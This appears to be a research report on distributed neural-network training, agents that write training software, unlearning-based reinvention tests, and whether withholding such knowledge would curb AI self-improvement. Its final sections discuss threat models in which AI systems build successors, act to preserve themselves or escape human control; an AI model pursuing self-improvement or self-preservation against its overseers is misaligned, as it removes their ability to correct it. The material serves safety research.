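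The ring algorithm had been published five years earlier. Thakur and colleagues had also put efficient versions of all-reduce, reduce-scatter and all-gather into MPICH, a standard MPI library. Yet TensorFlow, Google's later framework, still used parameter servers for distributed training. When Uber's engineers ran its standard benchmarks on 128 GPUs, they lost about half of the hardware's capacity. A single parameter server became a bottleneck, while traffic to several could saturate the network. Users also had to learn new concepts and restructure their programs, which introduced bugs that were hard to diagnose. According to *Horovod* (2018), Uber's paper on its library, many researchers avoided the trouble by staying on a single GPU.

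Parameter servers remained in use after Baidu's post. *MXNET-MPI* (2018) describes how to embed MPI in a framework built around them. As late as April 2019, *Distributed Deep Learning Strategies For Automatic Speech Recognition* dismissed synchronous training, in which all workers wait for one another at every step, as unacceptably slow on shared or cloud machines.

In a system with several parameter servers, each server stores and updates its own part of the parameters. Deep learning engineers later rediscovered this idea as sharded data parallelism, in which the GPUs act as the servers. Engineers had divided parameters this way since 2012, but nobody published the version with GPUs and collective operations until 2019.

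### Reasons for the delay

Much of the delay had causes other than the difficulty of the ideas, most obviously that few people needed them. A 9-layer speech network in *Deep Speech 2* had 70 million parameters, which took up 280 megabytes, while the activations for a batch of 64 short recordings took up 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the parameters among GPUs would therefore have saved little memory. In a 2017 talk, Andrew Gibiansky, a research scientist at Baidu, advised engineers not to scale until they had to, because doing it well would take a lot of time.

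Slow networks explain less of the delay. Baidu's post considers a language model with 300 million parameters, where each GPU in a ring has to send 2.4 gigabytes per step. This takes 19 seconds over gigabit Ethernet, at 125 megabytes per second, while the computation takes 0.37 seconds. No better algorithm could have closed that gap, but a worker that sends its gradients to parameter servers and fetches new parameters also moves 2.4 gigabytes. A slow network is therefore a good reason to train smaller models or use fewer machines, but hardly a reason to prefer parameter servers. By 2017 Uber was getting 88% of ideal speed from Horovod on 25-gigabit Ethernet. Faster network hardware increased training speed by only 3 to 4% for two of the three image models it tested, though by 30% for the third.

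MPI libraries were also less ready for GPUs than the literature suggests. Baidu's speech team compared its own ring all-reduce with the one in OpenMPI, another standard library. Over one pass through the English training data on 8 GPUs, all-reduces took 13.6 hours with OpenMPI and 41 minutes with Baidu's version. On 128 GPUs, Baidu's version was still 3.8 times as fast. Much of the gain came from avoiding unnecessary copies between GPU and CPU memory. An engineer who called the standard routine in 2015 might well have concluded that all-reduce was too slow for training. Baidu's engineers built their version from MPI's send and receive calls and a few CUDA routines for the additions, which is work the parallel programmer can do.

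Many people also believed that large-scale training had to be asynchronous. This made sense on a shared cluster, where one slow machine holds up all the others if training is synchronous. Researchers with their own GPUs probably adopted the habit along with the software. Baidu's team rejected asynchronous training mainly because its results are not reproducible, and the team had often found serious bugs by tracing unexplained differences between runs. *Accelerating Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech*, a 2017 workshop paper, reports that asynchronous training had high overhead and poor accuracy with only 4 GPUs.

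Finally, few people worked in both fields. Bryan Catanzaro, one of those who did, co-wrote the 2013 paper on GPU clusters while at NVIDIA. According to The Next Platform, he then became the first employee of Baidu's AI lab in Silicon Valley. He also co-wrote the Deep Speech 2 and Megatron-LM papers. His repeated involvement suggests that people who knew both fields carried the ideas between them. It also means that the rows of the table are not independent observations.

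Few of these obstacles would slow the parallel programmer. A request to train a large model supplies the need, modern clusters have fast links and GPU communication libraries, and MPI programmers routinely synchronise their processes. The delays in the table therefore probably overstate how far the programmer has to go in the porting version of the question. They are of little use for the from-scratch version, because everyone in this history already had a neural network that worked on one machine.

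### Ring all-reduce at Baidu

Gibiansky's Baidu talk, *Effectively Scaling Deep Learning Frameworks*, follows nearly the same reasoning the parallel programmer would use. For a network with a gigabyte of parameters, he compared summing the gradients on one GPU with summing them around a ring. With 8 GPUs and links of 6 gigabytes per second, the first method takes 2.3 seconds per step, so the GPUs compute only 12% of the time. The ring takes 0.3 seconds, about as long as the computation.

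As Gibiansky saw it, the options were to give up synchronous training or improve communication. He described the ring algorithm as well known in high-performance computing, so Baidu's contribution was to recognise that it fitted the problem.

The engineering took much longer than the reasoning. Baidu's lab worked with the ring for two years in an internal C++ framework, where users had to write both the forward and the backward pass by hand. The framework reached about half of the cluster's peak speed, while it was hard to get most TensorFlow models that Gibiansky had worked with to 20%. The lab did the same in TensorFlow only in the year or so before the talk. On paper, the change adds one operation between the backward pass and the update, but Gibiansky called it "a large amount of engineering work", because CUDA, MPI and TensorFlow weren't designed to work together. These periods include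 ordinary use as well as development, so they are upper limits on the effort.

The system scaled well but not perfectly. For the 300-million-parameter language model, Baidu's post reports that throughput grows linearly up to 40 GPUs. A step took 370 milliseconds on one GPU and 650 to 700 on 40, so 40 GPUs did the work of 21 to 23. For another training job on 40 GPUs, insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017) gives a speedup of 31. The lab had tested its internal system on up to 128 GPUs but rarely used so many. Batches large enough to occupy more than 40 made its models worse, a limit that engineers could not have predicted from knowing MPI.

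### Supercomputing specialists who turned to training

AxoNN is the best-documented case of supercomputing researchers building their own training framework. The group, based at the University of Maryland, presented its first version in *AxoNN* (2021). That version used message-driven scheduling, in which each GPU's next task depends on which data has arrived. A memory optimisation cut GPU memory use to a quarter and sped up training by 13%. Three years later, the group was a finalist for the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, with a system that combines three-dimensional matrix multiplication with data parallelism.

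Singh and colleagues' paper on this later system has 12 authors, including machine learning researchers. The table gives the speeds they report. They count each AMD MI250X as two devices.

| Devices | Model size | Operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 NVIDIA A100 | 40 billion parameters | 620 quadrillion | 49% |
| 32,768 halves of AMD MI250X | 320 billion parameters | 1,381 quadrillion | 22% |
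| 6,144 NVIDIA H100 | 60 billion parameters | 1,423 quadrillion | 23% |

On A100 GPUs this is close to the 52% that Narayanan and colleagues reached with Megatron-LM on 3,072 of them. The lower shares on the other machines show how far short of peak speed even specialists can fall. The AxoNN group had to tune matrix multiplication separately for each machine, and they built a performance model to choose among the many possible grids. This simple model counted only communication, assumed rings throughout and ignored latency. Besides running benchmarks, the group used AxoNN to fine-tune a language model with 405 billion parameters.

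The Maryland group spent three years trying to beat existing systems on some of the world's largest computers, and a first working version took only part of that time. The three years therefore don't measure how long it takes to reinvent distributed training. The group also had help that the parallel programmer wouldn't have, because its members could read the papers on Megatron-LM, ZeRO and PipeDream and compare their code with working systems. Their record is evidence that specialists with these advantages and access to large machines can match the best frameworks.

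Other specialists built on existing software. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how a team adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, an existing combination of two frameworks, to Frontier's AMD processors. According to ORNL, the laboratory that operates Frontier, the trillion-parameter model ran for a few hours on about 100 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of what full training would require. *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier* notes that the methods, framework, model architecture and GPU libraries all existed already. Fitting them together and finding good settings was still enough work for a research paper.

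### How small a stack can be

Once someone has settled the design, the code for distributed training can be very short. With Horovod, a user adds only four operations to a single-GPU TensorFlow program: starting the library, assigning a GPU to each process, wrapping the optimizer so that it averages gradients, and broadcasting the initial parameters. Horovod and the MPI and NCCL libraries handle the communication between processes.

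Teaching codebases leave more of the work visible. Andrej Karpathy's llm.c includes a program of about 1,000 lines of C that trains GPT-2 on a CPU, with the backward pass written by hand. This is close to the serial program that the parallel programmer receives in the porting version. The project's GPU version adds data parallelism and can divide the optimizer state among GPUs. Hugging Face's picotron covers data, tensor, pipeline and context parallelism. According to its documentation, the training script, the model and the main file for each of the four methods are each under 300 lines, so the six files total less than 1,800 lines.

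Both projects rely on NVIDIA's libraries for collective communication and most of the fast matrix multiplication, and picotron also relies on PyTorch for the backward pass. The parallel programmer would have NVIDIA's libraries but not PyTorch, so it would need to write the backward pass itself, as Karpathy did. Neither project has expert parallelism, an automatic planner or a system for replacing failed machines during a run.

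The line counts are a fair guide to how much code a working stack needs, but they exclude the versions the developers threw away. Picotron's developers also knew which four methods to implement before they started coding.

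## What AI systems have built and reinvented

AI agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs in a loop, have also written training software. Like picotron's developers, they knew what they were building. Their projects show how quickly AI can do the engineering. To test whether AI can also come up with the ideas, researchers have to withhold those ideas from it. So far they have tried this with textbook algorithms and research findings.

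### Agents with a framework to consult

According to *ForgeTrain* (2026), the project page of a training framework from the open-source group OpenBMB, an agent wrote the whole framework without human edits. The framework trained a half-billion-parameter language model on 64 GPUs at an MFU of 44.13%, compared with about 40% for Megatron-LM on the same hardware. A second version, for an 8-billion-parameter model, combines 2-way tensor parallelism with four data-parallel copies and reaches 50.9% on one machine. These are the developers' own figures. The May 2026 release left out the harness (the prompts and tests that steered the agent), so outsiders could not repeat the process.

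The agent repeatedly read a reference framework, wrote code, launched a training job, searched the logs for the cause of any failure, and kept a change only if it passed a test. In the first stage, the forward and backward passes had to match the reference bit for bit. The agent then had to train on 8 data-parallel GPUs with a loss within 1% of the reference over a long run. In the second stage, it spent 30 rounds on each GPU operation and kept the fastest version.

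The reference was Megatron-LM, a complete parallel program, whereas the porting version of the question supplies only a serial one. The smaller model was also easy to lay out, because its training state, at 16 bytes per parameter, takes up about 8 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. ForgeTrain is therefore good evidence that agents can do the engineering labour, including tuning GPU routines, but it provides almost no evidence about how they would find the layouts.

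Agents in an NVIDIA project wrote lower-level software, of the kind the parallel programmer would have to write because it has no PyTorch. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which took about two months and has its own reverse-mode automatic differentiation and GPU memory management. People set the goals but didn't review individual changes or run the tests. The core has about 63,500 lines of C++ and CUDA, and the tests have another 54,000. The agents compared many of the system's results with PyTorch's.

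The system trained three small networks with loss curves similar to PyTorch's, but took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long as PyTorch. One cause was a lock that allows only one backward pass at a time, which makes the program easier to get right but can leave fast GPU routines waiting for work. Xu and colleagues call this a "Frankenstein" effect, in which individually reasonable parts form a slow system.

Because of one bug, the agents' software reused GPU buffers for accumulating gradients without clearing them first, and the loss diverged only after many steps. Comparing gradients with a serial program on a single step could easily have missed this. The agents fixed the bug and added tests that run for many steps.

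VibeTensor has no full distributed runtime. Its multi-GPU experiment used a plugin built around existing ring all-reduce routines from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library. With a fixed batch per GPU, four GPUs processed 1.7 times as many examples per second as one, or 42% of ideal scaling. An MPI programmer's first attempt might look similar, but the agents started with knowledge of PyTorch and could check their answers against it.

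### Where the agents' time goes

*PithTrain* (2026) presents a framework designed to be easy for agents to modify. It has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with 149,000 for Megatron-LM, and supports pipeline, sharded data, context and expert parallelism. In tests on five configurations of mixture-of-experts models, it was faster than Megatron-LM and TorchTitan on four and about 5% slower than Megatron-LM on the fifth. Agents helped optimise its GPU routines. The line count is a better guide than picotron's to how much code a competitive stack needs, although PithTrain also relies on PyTorch.

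The paper also measures how long an agent takes to extend a framework. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 added four published techniques to each of the three frameworks, with a reference implementation to check against. It succeeded in all three attempts at every task. The table gives the median session length in minutes, with the minutes of GPU use in brackets.

| Technique added | Megatron-LM | TorchTitan | PithTrain |
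|---|---|---|---|
| Differential Transformer | 47 (34) | 50 (40) | 38 (28) |
| Dynamic Mixture of Experts | 84 (49) | 141 (94) | 60 (42) |
| Mixture of Block Attention | 62 (50) | 105 (78) | 39 (28) |
| MoE++ | 89 (59) | 71 (52) | 63 (40) |

By these medians, the GPUs were running for roughly 60 to 80% of each session, even though the agent had a working framework and a published design. An agent that reasoned instantly but ran the same tests would still have needed well over half the time. These are small jobs on a single machine, so the share could be different for a whole training stack.

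When PithTrain's developers gave an AI agent a written procedure for checking that a modified program still trains correctly, the median number of turns it took fell from 114 to 34. GPU use stayed about the same, at 22.5 minutes with the procedure and 20.8 without.

### Porting serial code

*Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (Bantel, Roth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task much closer to the porting version. Given a serial program for a numerical problem, the agents had to write a parallel one for a machine with 64 processor cores. They could compile their code and compare its output with the correct answer for a small input. The study covered seven problems, four programming interfaces and five openly available models with 4 to 35 billion parameters.

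The three strongest models produced correct and genuinely parallel programs in 57 to 82% of cases. The two weakest almost never succeeded, mainly because they rarely compiled what they had written. Across all five models, 90 of the 108 programs that the model had compiled at least once gave correct results, compared with 5 of the 67 it had never compiled.

Bantel and colleagues' counts for the three strongest models suggest that success depends at least as much on how difficult the algorithm is as on how familiar the interface is. They conclude, however, that familiarity matters more. That would favor an AI system skilled in parallel programming, which can already use its interfaces well.

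| Grouped by | Group | Correct and parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | OpenMP Tasking | 17 of 21 |
| Interface | HPX | 17 of 21 |
| Interface | StarPU | 16 of 21 |
| Interface | TTG, the newest and least documented | 11 of 21 |
| Problem | Approximating π | 11 of 12 |
| Problem | Vector addition and matrix products | 34 of 36 |
| Problem | LU factorisation and linear systems | 12 of 24 |
| Problem | Cholesky factorisation | 4 of 12 |

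The models did well on problems whose parts are independent and poorly on factorisations, where many tasks must wait for the results of others. Data parallelism resembles the independent problems, while pipeline parallelism is more like a factorisation. One Cholesky factorisation program mistakenly had the runtime system track the addresses of temporary variables instead of the matrix blocks they pointed to, so the tasks could run in any order.

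Some of the other failures were correct programs with no parallelism. One model submitted an entire serial factorisation as a single task. The agents checked their answers but seldom measured whether more cores made the program faster. On a cluster, such a program would run out of memory immediately if the network were too large for one GPU. Otherwise, only a timing test would reveal the problem.

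A program for approximating π failed because it converted the number of steps to a 32-bit integer, which turned the 2³² steps of the full-size problem into zero. Small tests cannot reveal this error.

One of the best model-written programs multiplied two matrices in 0.159 seconds, compared with 0.176 seconds for the widely used OpenBLAS library. But parallel algorithms for these problems are in textbooks, so the models could combine the serial program with methods from their training data.

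### Twenty algorithms, removed one at a time

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to take that knowledge away. They chose 20 well-known algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each pair of model and algorithm, they made the model unlearn the algorithm by training it further until it no longer revealed the knowledge. They then gave it a programming problem that calls for the algorithm.

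The unlearning had two stages. The model first trained on about 3,000 questions related to the algorithm, paired with answers like "I don't know". It then repeatedly answered 40 to 60 more such questions. Another language model graded the answers, and an answer earned a reward only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. To preserve the model's other abilities, the training also included the original model's answers to unrelated mathematics and programming questions.

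In the test, a solution had to be correct and nearly as fast as a standard implementation of the missing algorithm. One hint level gave only the problem, one added the general idea, and one described the algorithm step by step. The model had 128 attempts at each level, with up to 20 rounds per attempt. It could run Python code, and after each failed submission a copy of the model explained what was wrong. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of algorithms the model found at least once.

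| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | No hint | General idea | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% (19) | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% (17) | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% (20) | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not found by any model. Difficulty ratings from Luogu, a site for competitive programmers, predicted most of these failures. The models found 11 of the 12 algorithms with the lowest ratings and none of the 6 with higher ones. The other two had no rating, and the models found neither.

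One of those two was Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which splits each matrix into four blocks and uses seven block products instead of the obvious eight. The two Qwen models couldn't solve this problem without hints even before unlearning, so only Gemma's result is informative. Its success rate without hints fell from 60.9% to zero after unlearning, even though the problem statement required a running time proportional to n^(log₂ 7), which points to seven products. Gemma also failed all 128 attempts with the general hint, which was to use fewer than eight products. With the step-by-step hint, which listed all seven products, it succeeded 88.3% of the time, which shows that it could turn formulas into code.

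The exception among the low-rated algorithms is the Boyer-Moore majority vote, which finds the value that makes up more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter, which goes up when the next value matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. When the counter is at zero, the next value becomes the candidate. The algorithm takes only a few lines of code, yet the models never found it in 384 attempts without hints. The length of a program is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to think of. Sharded optimizer state, which needs little code beyond data parallelism, may also be harder to think of than its length suggests.

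One of Gemma's programs for the majority problem picked 64 positions in a pseudorandom order and counted how often each value occurred. It passed the automatic tests, but Zhao and colleagues rejected it because an unlucky input could make it fail. It would have been good enough for most practical purposes. A restricted system also doesn't need to reinvent a particular method, as long as it finds one that works.

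More time to think had limited benefit. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5% of attempts with no feedback on its failures, 30.1% with feedback from a copy of itself, and 36.6% with feedback from a much stronger model, but it found 10 algorithms in all three cases. The models usually found everything they would find within two to five rounds. Without feedback, their reasoning grew shorter until some stopped trying or attributed their failures to the test. Fresh attempts were more promising than longer ones, probably because a model's first idea largely determines what it tries later.

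### Forgotten or forbidden

These results may overstate or understate what a model with no knowledge of the algorithm could work out. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that they may be too high. Unlearning may leave some knowledge behind, so they regard the success rates as an approximate upper bound on the ability to reinvent. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths in a network, supports their concern. It was the hardest algorithm to remove, judging by how often the models still revealed it in tests. Gemma even solved the problem more often after unlearning (88.3%) than before (52.3%), so its successes can hardly count as reinvention.

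The way the unlearning worked may have biased the result in the opposite direction. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the grader was instructed to count a correct description of the central mechanism as a disclosure, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. One of the training questions asked how to find the shortest path when all distances are non-negative, which is almost the test problem. The training therefore penalised the model for giving the answer, whether it remembered it or worked it out.

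A failed attempt by Qwen3-4B-Thinking suggests that this mattered. The model considered processing the points in order of their current distance, which is the central idea of Dijkstra's algorithm. It then dropped the idea on the grounds that it belonged to Prim's algorithm, which solves a different problem, and returned to an approach that was too slow. A model that had never read about Dijkstra's algorithm would have no particular reason to reject the idea that way. The results are therefore not a reliable upper bound.

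The models did well when given step-by-step hints, which shows that they could still write the code. Because those hints supply the idea, the results don't show whether the models could still look for it.

Unlearning can also damage abilities unrelated to the target. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the average score fell from 81.3% to 77.1% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 82.2% to 68.0% for Gemma. Gemma scored 45.6% after unlearning how to invert the Burrows-Wheeler transform, a step in data compression, so general damage may partly explain its failure to reinvent that algorithm. Strassen's method is a clearer case, since Gemma still scored 71.1% after unlearning it. Each figure comes from a single unlearning run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

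### How far small models speak for large ones

Zhao and colleagues also ran a milder test, which included two larger models. They didn't change the models' parameters, but stopped the models from writing the name of the algorithm or of related ones. The table gives the share of successful attempts without hints.

| Model | All algorithms, names allowed | All algorithms, names blocked | Strassen's method, names blocked |
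|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 43.8% |

With names blocked, the two larger models still solved each problem in at least a fifth of their attempts, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking never solved four of them. The larger models seem to depend less on a name to start. But blocking names doesn't remove a model's knowledge of the algorithms, and it can write one from memory without naming it. Blocking also interfered with ordinary reasoning, because names share their first letters with other words. To suppress Dijkstra's algorithm and its relatives, the researchers had to stop one model from writing "Success" at the start of a word. Scores on the mathematics problems fell by 6 percentage points on average.

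*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether frontier models could rediscover the findings of three published machine learning papers. Agents received each paper's main research question and the materials to investigate it, but not the findings, and had no internet access. Each run used six agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Across the three papers, the agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings. AI Scientist-v2, an existing research system, rediscovered 14 to 21% with the same experiment time when run on each of the three models separately.

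Nobody had removed anything from these models, and the earliest of the papers appeared at a 2025 conference, so a model's training data might have covered it. Du and Chung partly address this with two further questions that had no source paper. Some of the agents' answers closely matched findings that human researchers published after the models' training data ended, so recall can't easily explain those answers.

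The gap between 62.7% and 14 to 21% suggests that a model's apparent ability depends heavily on how its work is organised. The more successful system made each agent commit to a research direction for a minimum period and regularly prompted it to reassess whether the direction was worthwhile. On one paper, removing both mechanisms lowered the recovery rate from 75.8% to 57.9%. A reinvention test that gives a model a simple loop and a Python interpreter may therefore understate what the model could do with a better setup.

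The agents did worst, at 41.9%, on the paper that required them to train networks themselves; for the other two, they were given trained networks. They often focused on making the networks perform well and neglected to explain how the networks worked. They also tended to miss findings that built on earlier discoveries. Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, but parts of a training stack also build on earlier parts, as sharding does on data parallelism.

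The failures of the small models are therefore weak evidence about current frontier systems. But they show that a model can have all the surrounding knowledge and still not find an algorithm, even when the problem statement gives the target speed. Nobody has yet run the same test on a frontier model with knowledge of the algorithm actually removed.

### The missing experiment

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed such experiments as a general test of scientific discovery before Zhao and colleagues carried out a version of them. In an ablation test, researchers remove a result from a model's knowledge and then ask the model to derive it again. They must also remove material such as paraphrases, code, the intermediate results that lead to it, and chains of facts from which a model could piece it together. The model works with a set of permitted tools, and an automatic checker,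 such as a set of hidden tests, evaluates its answer. Researchers also test for knowledge that survived the removal and for damage to unrelated abilities.

Yang reported no experiments but suggested starting with the Knuth-Morris-Pratt method for searching text, which is one of the 20 algorithms that Zhao and colleagues removed. Before unlearning, the three models solved the problem in 89 to 100% of attempts. Afterwards they never solved it without a hint, and a hint giving the general idea raised their success rate to at most 16%.

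None of the 20 algorithms involves distributed training, and none of the projects described here removed knowledge of training frameworks from a model. Most of what is needed for an ablation test on training stacks already exists, and such a test would answer the question about the parallel programmer far more directly than any of the evidence so far.

**What to remove.** Yang's rule would remove too much here. It would exclude the split of an all-reduce into two halves, which is an intermediate step toward sharded data parallelism but which the parallel programmer knows by definition. A better rule is to remove everything that applies parallel computing to neural networks, including papers, tutorials, forum posts and framework code, and to keep the literature on MPI, matrix multiplication, particle sweeps and automatic differentiation. Some documents would need editing, such as manuals for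 GPU communication libraries, which often mention deep learning.

The cleanest way to do this is to train a model from the start on text without the forbidden material, but at frontier scale that would be very expensive. Unlearning is cheaper, but it should penalise recall without penalising derivation, which is hard to arrange because the grader is given the same words in both cases. Two comparisons would help to interpret the results. Testing the original model under the same conditions would show how well a system does when it has already learned the methods. Testing a model that had unlearned an unrelated subject by the same procedure would show how much of any decline is general damage.

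The model would receive a serial program that trains a small transformer, written in C and CUDA without PyTorch, and manuals for MPI, CUDA and NCCL. It would also need a cluster, though a simulated one is enough for most of the test. The simulator would do the arithmetic for small networks, enforce a memory limit on each process, and estimate the time taken by computation and messages, using a latency and a bandwidth for each link.

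Small networks can reproduce the memory problem of large ones. A network with 10 million parameters has about 160 megabytes of training state. If each process is limited to 80 megabytes, the network has nearly the same memory problem as the running example on 80-gigabyte GPUs, at about a thousandth of the size.

Researchers could change the limits to make different methods attractive. The table gives four possible settings, each with a hint that states the general idea.

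| Setting | Method that suits it | General hint |
|---|---|---|
| Ample memory, large batch | Data parallelism | The gradient is a sum over examples |
| Too little memory for the training state, fast links | Sharded data parallelism | Not every process needs its own copy of everything |
| Fewer sequences than processes, fast links | Tensor parallelism | Choose the split of the second matrix to suit the first |
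| Too little memory for the training state, slow links | Pipeline parallelism | Different layers can work on different pieces of the batch |

**How much to hint.** Zhao and colleagues always stated the running time that a solution should achieve. From this, a model can infer that a solution exists, which the engineers who first had to split a large network couldn't be sure of. The test should therefore start with two versions without hints. One would state a target for speed and memory, and the other would only ask for the fastest program the model can write. Later versions would give general hints and then step-by-step instructions. A model that succeeded only with the instructions could do the engineering but not find the idea.

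**How to score it.** A program should pass if it stays within the memory limit and its parameters match the serial program's, up to rounding, after several hundred steps. A single step is not enough, as the uncleared buffers in VibeTensor showed. The speed score would be the simulated time per step relative to an expert's plan. It shouldn't matter whether the program uses the method in the table, because the practical concern is whether the system can train a large network.

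Researchers should also record separately how much reasoning each success took, how much time went into experiments, and how many versions the model wrote and threw away. A success rate alone would not distinguish a model that finds sharding in an hour from one that needs a thousand attempts. To detect surviving knowledge, researchers could search the model's reasoning for terms such as "ZeRO" that appear in none of the material it received. They could also check whether a little further training brings the knowledge back, which Yang recommends as part of the audit.

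Testing the model's know-how would require a real cluster and a fixed budget of GPU-hours, because a simulator can't test it. The score would compare the loss the model reaches with the loss reached by a team that has read the published guides.

The from-scratch version would be harder to set up. Unlearning is unlikely to remove a subject as widespread in modern text as neural networks, so researchers would have to train a model on text that doesn't mention them. They would then give the model a large set of examples instead of a serial program, along with a measure of how well its program predicts new ones, and they could no longer check the model's work against a correct answer.

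## What withholding this knowledge would achieve

Developers might withhold knowledge of training software because an AI system that can't build such software is less able to improve itself or create a successor. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that if AI systems became as good as the best researchers in an AI laboratory, the laboratory could run many copies of them on its training hardware, and the copies would speed up work on the next generation. In principle, this could continue until AI development no longer needed people, which would make oversight and regulation much harder.

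Besides a training stack, a system would need data, hardware and ideas for a better network to do this. It could retrain a small model on a single GPU without tensor parallelism, pipelines or any other parallel layout, so withholding the layouts matters mainly for large models.

### What the proposals say about machine learning

Published designs for safer AI mostly restrict systems in other ways.

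STEM AI, a proposal from 2020, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which partly reveal a model's internal workings, to check that it isn't thinking about anything else. The aim is to keep the model from understanding people, so that it is less able to trick them. The proposal doesn't exclude machine learning, which is a branch of engineering and mathematics. It does acknowledge that a model confined to these subjects could still create models that aren't. The model's inventions could also make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any safer.

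Arbital's wiki page *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a powerful AI system that runs algorithms people understand and doesn't extensively modify itself. Its power might come from a very large cluster, and people would continuously monitor what it was working on. The system could know all about machine learning. Its safety comes from not using that knowledge to improve itself, so developers would have to give up whatever gains self-improvement might bring.

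Arbital adds that good intentions aren't enough to keep a system from improving itself. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic, so they built calculators. A system that can't change its own algorithms might likewise build a tool that thinks the way it would prefer to. One participant in the discussion sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems that help design AI, something people already do with powerful software tools. Another asks how to classify an agent that gradually replaces the features it extracts from data with better ones. A restricted system for science would raise the same question, because fitting better models to data is part of its job.

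Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and estimates the probability of answers but has no goals of its own. They also suggest that a safe general system could write the training data for a narrow one. If the narrow system's domain excluded expert knowledge of persuasion and hacking, for example, it couldn't escape human control by itself. But they note that a narrow system that acts to preserve itself might find a way to create more capable versions of itself, or cooperate with other AI systems that have the skills it lacks. They also want Scientist AI to help people build more intelligent systems safely, and withholding knowledge of machine learning from it would defeat that purpose.

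In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) come closer to filtering out AI research. They suggest removing papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour by AI systems. A paper on pipeline schedules would pass such a filter, so the case for withholding training software needs separate arguments.

### Three places to draw the line

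Developers who want to withhold training software have to decide how much of the surrounding knowledge to remove with it. The table compares three hypothetical choices, each removing more than the one above it. The comparison follows from the derivations of the layouts, not from any of the proposals.

| Developers remove | The system could still work out | It would lack | Legitimate work that suffers |
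|---|---|---|---|
| Training frameworks and their papers | A serial program, data parallelism and the splitting of matrix products; with more effort, pipelines and sharding | Ready-made code, and know-how if the filter covers it | Research software built on PyTorch |
| Neural-network training as well | The backward pass, from adjoint methods | A network design that works, and a reason to look for one | Fields that use neural networks as tools |
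| Collective operations and distributed linear algebra as well | Slower ways to add arrays and multiply matrices | Efficient communication | Most large simulations |

**Removing only the frameworks** leaves a system that can still write a serial program to train a network on one GPU. Its task is then always to port that program, which is the case where the evidence for a short step is strongest. This removal would do little harm, although scientists who fit models with PyTorch would get less help. A filter that looks for frameworks would also probably keep a paper on the critical batch size, which is about training but not about any framework.

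**Removing neural-network training as well** leaves the system facing the from-scratch version of the problem, at least until a user pastes a serial program into a prompt. The system could still derive the backward pass from adjoint methods, but it would have little reason to try.

This choice harms science much more. Bengio and colleagues mention protein structure prediction and the detection of cancer in medical images as tasks at which narrow AI already outperforms people. A restricted system for protein research wouldn't understand how its field's most important software works and couldn't help find errors in it. The boundary is also hard to define. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics, is mathematically a single-layer neural network, and programs that fit a weather model to observations use gradients much as neural network training does.

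**Removing collective operations and distributed linear algebra as well** would do the most damage to science, because weather models, fluid solvers and particle transport codes all depend on this knowledge. It would add little protection, because a programmer who knew only how to send and receive messages could still add up the gradients from 64 GPUs. The GPUs pair off, and one of each pair sends its array to the other, which adds the two together. The 32 GPUs that now hold sums pair off again, and so on. After six rounds one GPU has the total, and six more rounds distribute it to the rest.

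In the running example, each round moves 19.3 gigabytes and takes 0.39 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second. The twelve rounds take 4.6 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds for a ring. With 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens per GPU, the computation takes 4.8 seconds, so a full step would take 9.4 seconds instead of 5.6. Training would be about 40% slower, and the developers would no longer have a system that could work on supercomputer code.

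Developers who wanted to make the from-scratch version harder would do better to remove knowledge of reverse-mode automatic differentiation and stochastic gradient methods, which make up most of a training step. That would hurt work on aircraft design and weather forecasting, where adjoints are important, but would not affect many other simulations.

### How well filtering removes a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data, using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a weaker version, a small language model reviewed the documents the keywords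 had caught in the final training stage and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions where they had to complete a text instead of choosing a lettered option. Their general abilities were not measurably worse. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred.

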